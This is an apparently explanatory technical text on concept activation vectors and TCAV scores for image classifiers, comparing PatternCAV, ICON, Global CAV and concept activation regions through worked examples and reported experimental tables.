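Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's activation is t + e, where t is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and e is noise, such as variation in lighting. The second unit's activation is e alone. Adding stripes to a picture raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0).

A classifier that used only the first activation would make mistakes because of the lighting noise. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes this noise, since (t + e) − e = t, so the best classifier has the direction (1, −1). The second weight is negative because the second activation helps to cancel the lighting, not because stripes lower that activation.

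If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2), the sensitivity along the true direction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, so stripes raise the logit. Along the classifier's direction, it is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so stripes appear to lower it. If every zebra photograph had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 0 instead of 1. The classifier would still sort all the held-out pictures correctly, so testing it on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

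Penalizing long weight vectors helps only if the penalty is large. For a least-squares classifier with penalty λ and noise of variance σ², the direction is proportional to (σ² + λ, −σ²), so the sensitivity in this example has the same sign as λ − σ². With a noise variance of 1 and a penalty of 0.01, the direction is (1.01, −1), almost the same as the direction without a penalty, (1, −1).

The scale of individual units causes a similar problem. Multiplying one unit's activations by ten and dividing the later weights on them by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Adding stripes then changes that unit's activation by ten times as much, but an unpenalised classifier gives the unit only a tenth of the previous weight. The CAV therefore points less along that unit's axis, although the concept's true direction points more along it. As a result, two networks that give identical outputs for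 every picture can get different TCAV scores.

### PatternCAV

Frederik Pahde and colleagues proposed a remedy called PatternCAV in *Navigating Neural Space*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A classifier predicts the label t from all the activations together. PatternCAV instead predicts each activation a<sub>j</sub> from the label, which gives the direction's entries as

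$$v_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_j,t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}$$

For yes-or-no labels, this is the difference of means. Noise unrelated to the label has no covariance with it and drops out on average, so PatternCAV gives (1, 0) in the example. If a unit's activations become ten times as large, so does its entry in the vector, but the gradient shrinks to a tenth, so the unit's contribution to the sensitivity stays the same. The direction wasn't new, but the paper explains why it should suit TCAV and tests it on trained networks.

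To find the true direction, the researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They printed a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and replaced one body part on computer-drawn birds. The difference between the two images' activations is the true direction for that pair. In VGG-16, an older image network, PatternCAV was closer to these directions than the SVM's CAV at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at telling the images apart, as expected. Rescaling the activations first improved the classifiers' CAVs, but PatternCAV was still closer. In a test with the timestamp, it was also less affected when the researchers used fewer examples or mislabelled some.

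This comparison somewhat favours PatternCAV, which uses the difference between the means of the two sets of pictures. If the sets are otherwise alike, that difference estimates the average of the paired differences, which is nearly the standard the researchers used. But the standard seems fair, because the average paired difference is also the change that TCAV is meant to simulate.

The researchers also used the birds to test the TCAV score. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The researchers measured how far the score was from 0.5, averaged over the classes. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum distance of 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, PatternCAV reached it but the classifiers' CAVs did not, although most of the classifiers were more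 than 90 per cent accurate on unseen images. For some birds with a defining wing, noise from the rest of the image outweighed the positive response at the wing, which made the overall sensitivity negative.

Because this measure ignores the sign, a score of 0 would also count as perfect. The networks needed every concept in this test, so the test doesn't show whether PatternCAV avoids false positives.

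Another experiment used CAVs to remove a shortcut from a network. The researchers trained networks on data in which a timestamp or extra brightness appeared in only one class. They then continued training with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV, to make the output stop depending on the artefact. If the CAV points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses sensitivity to something other than the artefact. The table gives the accuracy on test images that all carry the artefact.

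| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | SVM | Logistic regression | PatternCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
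| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

PatternCAV did best or nearly best in every case, but its advantage was large only for VGG-16 with the timestamp. For a real artefact, sticking plasters in the skin photographs, all the methods gave similar accuracy. CAVs may not be the best tool for correcting shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared several correction methods, including the CAV-based one, on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The most consistently effective method adds edited images to the training data.

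*Navigating Neural Space* still recommends a classifier for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. In the two-unit example, (1, −1) is the right direction for that purpose.

### When subtracting averages goes wrong

The argument for PatternCAV assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label. This assumption fails if the striped pictures differ from the others in something besides stripes. Suppose the first activation is now exactly t and the second measures the amount of grass. The striped pictures, many of them taken outdoors, have 0.5 more grass on average. The difference of means is then (1, 0.5), although adding stripes still moves the activations along (1, 0). If the logit's gradient is (1, −3), the true sensitivity is 1, but PatternCAV gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A classifier would get this case right, because the first activation alone separates the pictures and grass adds no information.

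So a classifier can give the wrong direction because it corrects for noise, and a difference of means can do so because it includes whatever accompanies the concept. More pictures of the same kind don't fix the second error, since they only make the estimate of (1, 0.5) more precise.

Rane and colleagues also tested the difference of means in their skin-cancer experiment with the timestamp. In their test images, the timestamp appeared only on pictures that also had the microscope lens, which the network did rely on. The difference of means gave the timestamp about 9 per cent of the total importance in every test collection. This share was steadier than the one from the classifier's CAV but still wrong, because no network had seen a timestamp in training.

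Correlation is probably not the whole explanation, because the share for the difference of means didn't rise as the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95 across the collections. Rane and colleagues calculated importance from the score's distance from 0.5. If all 18 variables in the comparison had been equally far from 0.5, each would have received 5.6 per cent. That distance can be large even for a random CAV, and they did no significance tests in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that an untested score is poor evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show how many of these false alarms a comparison with random CAVs would rule out.

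### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one in its label. By their definition, a CAV for red is entangled with triangles if

$$a^{+}\cdot v_{\text{red}}>a^{-}\cdot v_{\text{red}}$$

for every activation vector a<sup>+</sup> from a picture with a triangle and every a<sup>−</sup> from a picture without one. Taken literally, this is too strict. They note that the classifiers behind CAVs are typically 80 to 95 per cent accurate, so most CAVs fail to rank all the pictures correctly even for their own concept. In practice, entanglement is a matter of degree.

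To measure it, they train several CAVs for each concept, calculate the average cosine similarity for each pair of concepts, and display the results as a grid. They did this for three versions of their Elements images. When every combination was equally likely, red and triangle had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only shape that could be red, the similarity was slightly positive, and they attribute the high TCAV score for red to this. When red and triangle only ever occurred together, no choice of pictures from the dataset could have separated the two concepts, and their CAVs were almost as similar to each other as separately trained CAVs for red were to one another.

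Colours that exclude each other often had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network's direction for red also encodes "not blue" and "not green". But the random pictures used as negatives could produce the same pattern by themselves. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue on three perpendicular axes, and the random pictures contain all three colours equally often. The difference of means is then proportional to (2, −1, −1) for red and (−1, 2, −1) for green. Their cosine similarity is −0.5, although the network's own directions for the two colours are perpendicular.

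Weakly positive similarities are also hard to judge. CAVs vary with the random pictures, which lowers all the cosine similarities, including those between CAVs for the same concept. A similarity of 0.1 between two concepts is worrying if CAVs for the same concept have a similarity of only 0.2, but less so if they have a similarity of 0.9. The grid's diagonal shows these same-concept similarities.

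### Skin lesions and the choice of negatives

Nicolson and colleagues then examined a realistic case. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled in another collection of skin photographs. The concepts included regular and irregular streaks, and regular and irregular vascular structures (patterns of visible blood vessels). They also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves, as possible shortcuts. Each CAV used 70 pictures of its concept, and they repeated the procedure with 30 random choices of negatives.

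With random skin photographs as negative examples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, little better than guessing. The researchers therefore switched to photographs in which experts had marked the concept as absent, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. The classifiers for the shortcuts were 80 to 90 per cent accurate.

The new CAVs had a different defect. Concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with those for all other concepts. CAVs trained with random negatives did not show this pattern. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the two concepts had the same negatives.

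Simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the change in the activations when any vascular structures are present, and let r be the further change when they are irregular, with −r when they are regular. The mean activations for irregular and regular structures then differ from the mean for pictures without such structures by p + r and p − r. If p and r are at right angles and p is longer, the two CAVs point in similar directions, and both mostly represent the presence of blood vessels. A user who labels one of them "irregular" will misread it. Contrasting irregular structures directly with regular ones, as a relative CAV does, would cancel p and leave only r.

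Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores, because one can hardly detect the concepts and the other apparently doesn't represent them. The scores nevertheless looked convincing. Many agreed across several layers, they were much the same with either set of negatives, and irregular structures raised the score for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The conclusion still seems right. Agreement between the two sets would be reassuring if each CAV were known to represent its concept, but both may reflect something broader, such as how abnormal the lesion looks.

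### Where the examples come from

The choice of dataset matters, as does the choice of negatives within it. Nicolson and colleagues cite a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that CAVs are sensitive to the dataset used to define the concept. For example, images of stripes from a fashion catalogue also include fabric, studio lighting and people, while those from a wildlife collection include fur and grass.

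If the concept pictures and the negatives come from different collections, as with Broden and ImageNet in the Captum tutorial, the direction may also reflect differences between the collections, such as cropping, sharpness or typical subjects. A classifier can use these differences to separate the pictures, and a difference of means will include them. The held-out pictures come from the same two collections, so accuracy will be high whether the classifier relies on the concept or on these differences. Taking the negatives from the same collection as the concept pictures avoids this problem, if that collection has enough pictures without the concept.

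People can also deliberately manipulate concept-based explanations, and researchers have studied such attacks. A favourable score from someone with an interest in the result is therefore weaker evidence than one from an independent test.

### ICON: dividing the credit among correlated concepts

Researchers normally build a CAV for one concept at a time, without information about the others. In their August 2026 paper, Rane and colleagues argue that this is the underlying cause of the problem. Their alternative, ICON decomposition, analyses all the concepts together. It needs pictures that are each labelled for every concept and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, after allowing for the other concepts and the outcome.

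1. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. (This technique is called partial least squares.) Subtract what the pair accounts for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1 per cent.
2. For each mix of activations, add the concepts to a regression one by one, starting with the concept that has the largest weight in the mix. Credit each concept only with the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained.
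3. Add up each concept's credit over all the mixes. Whatever remains is the unexplained share, so that everything sums to 100 per cent.

Suppose stripes alone explain 50 per cent of the variation in some mix, grass alone explains 40 per cent, and both together explain 55 per cent, so they overlap by 35 points. If stripes have the larger weight, they get 50 per cent and grass gets 5. If grass has the larger weight, it gets 40 per cent and stripes get 15. The data don't determine how to assign the overlap. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving it to the concept with the largest weight is a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms.

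One test of ICON used synthetic images with 100 labelled concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the images. The correct importance of the other 15 was obtained from the process that generated the images, and each method's error was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two hidden layers examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while the importance that ICON gave them hardly changed.

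The comparison with CAVs is less informative because the correct answer was a share of the variation in the activations, which ICON, unlike a TCAV score, is designed to estimate. Rane and colleagues mention that the error of CAVs and probes is partly due to this difference in scale.

The skin-cancer experiment is a better test. It used ten networks, trained with the microscope lens in between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures. Across these networks, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about zero to 43 per cent of the total for all concepts and classes. For the network trained without the lens, the share stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the test images. The timestamp's share also stayed below 1 per cent.

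The test of whether ICON could detect a learned shortcut used images in which the lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. If a network relies on the lens but the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON's rule for overlaps assigns the shared credit to the diagnosis. The rule is most likely to hide a real shortcut when the correlation is strong. A low share for a concept that nearly always accompanies the diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores that concept.

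Two applications of ICON to brain scans included independent checks. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another network estimated people's ages. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variation in its output to age and less than 1 per cent to any of the other 30 concepts, leaving about 22 per cent unexplained. For six concepts that ICON or a probe had ranked highly, the researchers assembled test groups in which the concept was no longer correlated with age, and the network's errors didn't increase significantly. These applications compared ICON with probes, not with CAVs.

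ICON assumes that concepts affect the activations linearly. If the network represents a concept nonlinearly, part of that concept ends up in the unexplained share, along with every concept the user didn't think of, and ICON can't separate the two. It also measures only how much a concept accounts for, not whether the concept raises or lowers a logit. In the middle of a network, a large share may be information that later layers don't use, so Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through to the output and then testing the result with other methods.

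Labelling is a practical obstacle for ICON, which needs every concept labelled on the same pictures, whereas TCAV needs only a separate set of examples for each concept. In the simulations, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 pictures. A hospital with good records could manage that, but it would take real work for someone testing a concept such as stripes.

### Checks that reduce these errors

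A quick precaution is to compute each CAV both with a classifier and as a difference of means, then compare the signs of the sensitivities. In the examples above, shared noise made the classifier's result for stripes wrong, and extra grass made the difference of means wrong, but the two methods disagreed both times. A difference in sign is a reason to look for noise or an accompanying feature. Agreement is less informative, because neither method could separate red from triangles if the two always occurred together.

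If the user can name the things likely to appear with a concept, the best remedy is to balance them between the concept pictures and the negatives. Storås and Sundgaard did this with the other signs of disease in their retina photographs. For stripes, the user would need pictures of striped and plain animals in grass, and of striped and plain objects indoors. Nicolson and colleagues also flipped their pictures at random so that dark borders were not always on the same side, and the classifiers became more accurate.

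Users can also test for entanglement directly. To see whether a CAV for stripes responds to grass, they can take unstriped pictures with and without grass and compare their dot products with the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using the similarity grid to check relationships the user already knows, such as that regular and irregular streaks should not be each other's closest match. Repeating the whole test with different negatives, and with examples from a different collection, shows whether the result depends on those choices.

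It also helps to include a concept that the network can't have learned to use, like the timestamp in the skin-cancer experiment. If that concept gets a significant score, the same procedure can't be trusted for the concepts of interest. The unused concept should occur with other features about as often as the real concept does, because one added at random would be too easy a test.

The most direct check is to compare the same picture with and without the concept. Such pairs are easy to make for a ruler or a timestamp but hard for irregular blood vessels. The change in activations within each pair shows where the CAV should point. The pairs also show how much the concept changes the logit, and measuring this doesn't require a CAV.

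## Why do layers give different answers, and can they be combined?

A CAV belongs to one layer, so testing the concept of stripes at eight layers takes eight CAVs and gives eight scores. The scores can contradict each other even if every CAV represents stripes perfectly.

Suppose one unit in layer A measures the amount of stripes, t. Striped pictures have t = 4 and random ones have t = 0, so the CAV at layer A points towards larger t. A unit in the next layer, B, responds to missing stripes with the output u = max(0, 2 − t). The max(0, ·) here is the ReLU, which most image networks use to replace negative numbers with zero. The zebra logit is 6 − 3u. Striped pictures have u = 0 and random ones have u = 2, so the CAV at layer B points towards smaller u.

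Every zebra photograph has t close to 4. At layer A, the logit has levelled off, like the saturated logit in the earlier example, so the sensitivity is zero and stripes score 0. At layer B, the gradient is −3 and the CAV is −1, so the sensitivity is 3 for every photograph and stripes score 1.

Both calculations are correct. At layer A, adding stripes doesn't raise the logit for a zebra that already has plenty. At layer B, the logit depends on u, and removing all the stripes would raise u to 2 and lower the logit by 6. But the small step at layer B pushes u below zero, a value this unit can never produce.

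Nicolson and colleagues found contradictions like this in trained networks. In their synthetic Elements images, crosses raised the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate at both. In a ResNet-50, stripes raised the logits for tigers and leopards at the last layer tested, while the scores at earlier layers suggested no effect. The stripes CAVs were more than 96 per cent accurate at all these layers, so we can't use accuracy to decide which layer's score to believe.

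### When two vectors have the same effect

Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v<sub>1</sub> in the first layer and a vector v<sub>2</sub> in the second consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

Adding v<sub>1</sub> early then has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as adding v<sub>2</sub> later.

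Few mappings allow this. Since v<sub>2</sub> is a fixed vector, the difference f(a + v<sub>1</sub>) − f(a) must be the same for every a. Differentiating gives f′(a + v<sub>1</sub>) = f′(a), so the slopes of f must repeat after every step of v<sub>1</sub>. Integrating gives

$$f(a)=g(a)+Ma+b$$

where g is a function that repeats with period v<sub>1</sub>, M is a matrix and b is a constant. It follows that v<sub>2</sub> = Mv<sub>1</sub>, which must not be zero. A linear mapping meets the condition, because g can be a constant. A nonlinear one meets it only if its nonlinear part repeats with exactly the CAV as its period, which Nicolson and colleagues consider unlikely.

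The ReLU in the example fails the condition. Increasing t by 1 lowers u by 1 for a picture with t = 0 but doesn't change u for a picture with t = 4, so no single v<sub>2</sub> works for both. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, also fails, because raising its input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.23, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

This definition is stricter than TCAV requires, because TCAV takes tiny steps and uses only the sign of each effect. By the chain rule, a small step along v<sub>1</sub> at the early layer has the same effect as a step along J(a)v<sub>1</sub> at the later one, where J(a) contains the slopes of f at a. J(a)v<sub>1</sub> can point in different directions for different photographs, but TCAV uses the same v<sub>2</sub> for all of them. The two scores will still be similar if both directions give the same sign for most photographs.

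### How often layers disagree

To test consistency in practice, Nicolson and colleagues added a CAV to one layer's activations, scaled to about 1 per cent of the activations' average length. They measured the error as the distance between the resulting activations at a later layer and those produced by adding a second vector directly at that layer. For stripes in ResNet-50, using the later layer's own CAV as the second vector gave a smaller error than using CAVs from random pictures, so the two layers' CAVs had something in common. Even a vector that they optimised to minimise the error didn't reduce it to zero.

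CAVs from different layers may represent different parts of a concept. Pictures generated to match the CAVs for "car" showed box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

They also measured how often the scores conflict. Their consistency score is |2q − 1|, where q is the share of layers at which a concept scores above the average for random CAVs. It is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts at eight layers of ResNet-50. If eight layers fell on either side at random, the average would be 0.27. But 23 per cent of the combinations in Elements and 14 per cent in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest. So layers usually agree on the direction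 of an effect, but not often enough for a user to test one layer and assume that the others would match.

### The last hidden layer

In many networks, a linear map turns the last hidden layer's activations into logits. The zebra logit is then w · a + b, and its gradient is w for every photograph. The sensitivity is therefore always w · v, and the score for a single CAV is

$$\text{TCAV}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

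The same is true one layer earlier if only average pooling comes in between, because averaging is linear. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), every run at the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 0 or 1 for this reason. Nicolson and colleagues generally avoid such layers because TCAV is meant to summarise sensitivities that vary between inputs.

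Averaging over several runs, as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, gives intermediate scores again. *E-TCAV* reports an average of 0.533 for neckties at the last convolutional block of Inception V3, with a standard deviation of 0.507, which fits 16 runs that scored 1 and 14 that scored 0. Here, 0.53 means that about half the CAVs point in a direction that raises the logit for every photograph, whereas at an earlier layer it could mean that the logit rises for about half the photographs.

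With a difference-of-means CAV, the last layer's score has an even simpler interpretation. Before scaling to length one, the sensitivity is

$$w\cdot(\bar a_C-\bar a_N)=(w\cdot\bar a_C+b)-(w\cdot\bar a_N+b)$$

The right-hand side is the average zebra logit of the striped pictures minus that of the random ones, so stripes score 1 exactly when the striped pictures have the higher average. A user could check this by running both folders through the network, without any gradients or zebra photographs. The comparison can't show whether the stripes cause the difference, since the striped pictures may also contain more grass or more animals.

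### Using the last layer in place of earlier ones

*E-TCAV* (May 2026) proposes using the last hidden layer's score as an estimate for any of the final five layers. The user computes a difference-of-means CAV at the last layer, takes its dot product with w, and checks the sign. To test this shortcut, the researchers measured the agreement between each earlier layer l and the last layer p as

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\bigl(1-|\text{TCAV}_{c,l}-\text{TCAV}_{c,p}|\bigr)$$

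where 𝒞 is the set of concepts. If the last layer scores 0 or 1, an earlier layer that always scored 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5.

The experiments tested 28 concepts on three image networks, with four image datasets, and on the language model RoBERTa, with comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the agreement for ResNet-50. Layer 1 is the closest to the average pooling, which serves as the last layer.

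| Layers back from pooling | Celebrity faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

The first row isn't evidence for the shortcut. Only average pooling separates that layer from the last one, so difference-of-means CAVs from the same pictures must give the same sign at both. The other rows are more informative, and they show high agreement for faces and skin lesions. For ImageNet, where the concept was stripes and the classes were animals such as zebras and lions, results at the fifth layer back nearly contradicted those at the last.

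Agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of 60 cases across the three image networks. It didn't always fall steadily with distance. In DenseNet-121, agreement for faces was 0.200 one layer before pooling but 0.999 two layers before. In RoBERTa, agreement was 1.000 at all five earlier layers.

For ImageNet, the researchers instead recommend SVM directions, which agreed better in ResNet-50, although agreement still fell from 0.950 to 0.443 over the five layers. But a user can't tell which kind of CAV agrees better without computing the earlier layers' scores, which the shortcut is meant to avoid. The shortcut also saved only 13 to 32 per cent of the running time in the reported comparisons.

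The paper's necktie test is also weak evidence that the CAVs point in the right direction. Neckties scored close to 1 for the class "not blonde" at the last layer, but with difference-of-means CAVs this shows only that the model gave people with neckties higher "not blonde" logits, on average, than people without them.

### Global CAV: one vector for all layers

*E-TCAV* relies on existing agreement between layers, whereas Global CAV trains the vectors to agree. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues that when scores fluctuate across layers, users can't tell which layer to trust. Its method combines the CAVs from several layers.

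1. Compute ordinary CAVs for each concept at each layer. He and colleagues used 50 concept pictures and ten different sets of 50 random pictures.
2. Compress the CAVs to a common length, since layers differ in size. Each layer gets its own encoder, which shortens the vector to 4,096 numbers (2,048 for ResNet), and a decoder, which learns to restore the original direction.
3. Align the compressed vectors. A small network learns to bring vectors for the same concept from different layers closer together, and to move them away from CAVs that contrast two random sets. A penalty discourages it from changing each vector's direction too much.
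4. Fuse the aligned vectors. An attention module, which learns how much each layer's vector should influence the others, processes them together and averages the results into one global vector.
5. Decode the global vector back to each layer with that layer's decoder, and use the result in place of the original CAV to compute a TCAV score.

Step 4 has two training losses. The first is the variance of the scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>L</sub> at the L layers:

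$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}}=\operatorname{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L)$$

An ordinary TCAV score changes in jumps as sensitivities change sign, so training replaces the count with a smooth curve that gradually becomes steeper. The second loss is meant to preserve the concept's meaning:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=1-\cos(\tilde v_l,\hat v_l)$$

Here ṽ<sub>l</sub> is the global vector decoded to layer l, and v̂<sub>l</sub> is the layer's own aligned vector, decoded in the same way. He et al. give the variance loss three times the weight of the other loss.

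They tested GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet, with three textures for each of the classes zebra, spider web and honeycomb. The standard deviation across layers fell in all 27 combinations of model, class and texture. The table gives the results for zebras.

| Network and concept | Mean score, separate CAVs | Mean score, Global CAV | Standard deviation, separate CAVs | Standard deviation, Global CAV |
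|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet, zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet, dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2, striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2, zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2, dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2, striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
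| MobileNetV2, zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2, dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

In a further test with 500 pictures per concept, the standard deviation for "car" and the class "cab" fell from 0.176 to 0.098.

### Does agreement make the score right?

The training minimises the variance, so a lower variance shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the agreed score is correct. In the example with layers A and B, the gradient at layer A is zero, so stripes score 0 there whatever vector the method uses. The layers can agree only if stripes also score 0 at layer B, which requires reversing the CAV so that it points away from stripes. This reversal lowers the variance loss, and only the other loss penalises it.

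He and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on that second loss. When they removed the consistency losses from both training stages, the scores were about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed but the scores no longer contained information about the concept.

The agreed score also depends on the training settings. For stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet, the mean was 0.70 with the default settings. It rose to 0.84 when the two losses in step 4 had equal weight, and fell to 0.51 when step 3 put more weight on bringing the layers together. The scores varied least between layers with the default settings, but that doesn't show that 0.70 is the most accurate score.

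He and colleagues report that unrelated concepts no longer get inflated scores. This holds for dots in GoogLeNet, but for zebras, zigzags score the same as stripes in ResNet50V2 and higher in MobileNetV2. The alignment step contrasts each concept only with random CAVs, so it doesn't directly separate stripes from zigzags, and a global vector can still entangle concepts.

Another concern is that the variance loss uses photographs of the class being tested. In Global CAV, the class's gradients help shape the vector whose effect on that class the user then measures. An ordinary CAV depends only on the concept and negative sets, so those gradients can't influence it.

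Global CAV resisted manipulation better than ordinary TCAV in one case study. He et al. altered pictures of dots so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of stripes. The ordinary TCAV score for dots and zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the Global CAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. But the Global CAV score averaged over all layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, so the attack changed an apparently negative influence into a slightly positive one.

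Global CAV's heatmaps of where stripes appear covered more of the zebra and less of the sky than those from separate CAVs. This suggests the vector detects stripes better, but not that the network relies on them. A stronger test would use networks whose reliance on a concept is known, such as those with planted hospital tags or that ignore the colour of a bar. If Global CAV gave more accurate answers there than separate CAVs, its lower variance would be a real advantage.

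Agreement between CAVs is better evidence when they are computed separately, because nothing then forces them to agree. But they still all use the same concept pictures, so a confusion between stripes and grass can affect every layer in the same way. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma study, many scores agreed across layers even though the CAVs apparently didn't represent the intended concepts.

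### Choosing layers and reporting disagreement

Nicolson and colleagues favour later layers, where the activations contain less information irrelevant to the output and CAVs for complex concepts tend to be more accurate. But in their melanoma network, accuracy for dark borders and dark corners dropped in later layers, probably because these concepts depend on position. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a paper on detecting concepts in transformers, chooses the layer separately for each concept. The best layer for detection may not be the best for testing influence or for steering.

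Choosing several layers before computing any scores is safest. Testing eight layers and reporting only the highest score tends to overstate the concept's influence. The report should include the score at every layer, along with the CAV's held-out accuracy, the average score for random CAVs and the variation between runs. Any layer followed only by linear operations needs a separate note, because its average score is a proportion of CAVs rather than of photographs.

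Averaging contradictory scores hides useful information. The mean for layers A and B in the example is 0.5, which looks like no consistent effect, although removing the stripes would lower every zebra's logit by 6. The sensitivities are more informative, because the exact zeros at layer A suggest that the logit has levelled off there. A user who reports a Global CAV score should therefore also report the score for each layer.

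If the layers still disagree, the accurate conclusion may be that stripes raise the tiger logit at one layer and have no clear effect at earlier ones. Editing the stripes out of some tiger photographs would then be more informative than testing further layers.

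## What if a concept does not lie along a straight direction?

Every method so far, including Global CAV, represents a concept by one direction per layer, but for some arrangements of the activations no single direction works. Suppose a layer has two units. Half of the striped pictures have activations near (2, 0), the other half near (−2, 0), and the random pictures have activations near the origin. Both sets average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A linear classifier can't separate the two sets either. The origin is halfway between the two striped clusters, so the value of w · a + b there is the average of its values at the clusters. If both clusters are on the positive side of the boundary, the origin is too, and the classifier labels random pictures there as striped.

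The network may still use the stripes. Two ReLU units in the next layer can compute max(0, a<sub>1</sub>) and max(0, −a<sub>1</sub>), which add up to the absolute value of the first activation. If the zebra logit equals this sum, it is 2 for striped pictures and 0 for the others. Its gradient is (1, 0) at one cluster and (−1, 0) at the other, so a step to the right raises the logit for half the striped pictures and lowers it for the rest. If the zebras are split evenly between the clusters, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.5.

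*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains how an ordinary classifier could end up with a similar arrangement. To tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart, a network has to make these classes linearly separable at its last hidden layer, but its training doesn't require it to make striped animals linearly separable from plain ones. Suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped tigers and zebras from the plain lions and cows.

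### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region (CAR), the part of activation space where the concept is mostly present. This region may have a curved boundary and consist of several pieces. Their main assumption, which they call concept smoothness, is that activation space divides into this region and one where the concept is mostly absent, and that two nearby points in a densely populated area belong to the same region.

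A kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones, measures how close two points are. The usual choice is

$$\kappa(a,a')=e^{-\gamma^2\lVert a-a'\rVert^2}$$

where γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

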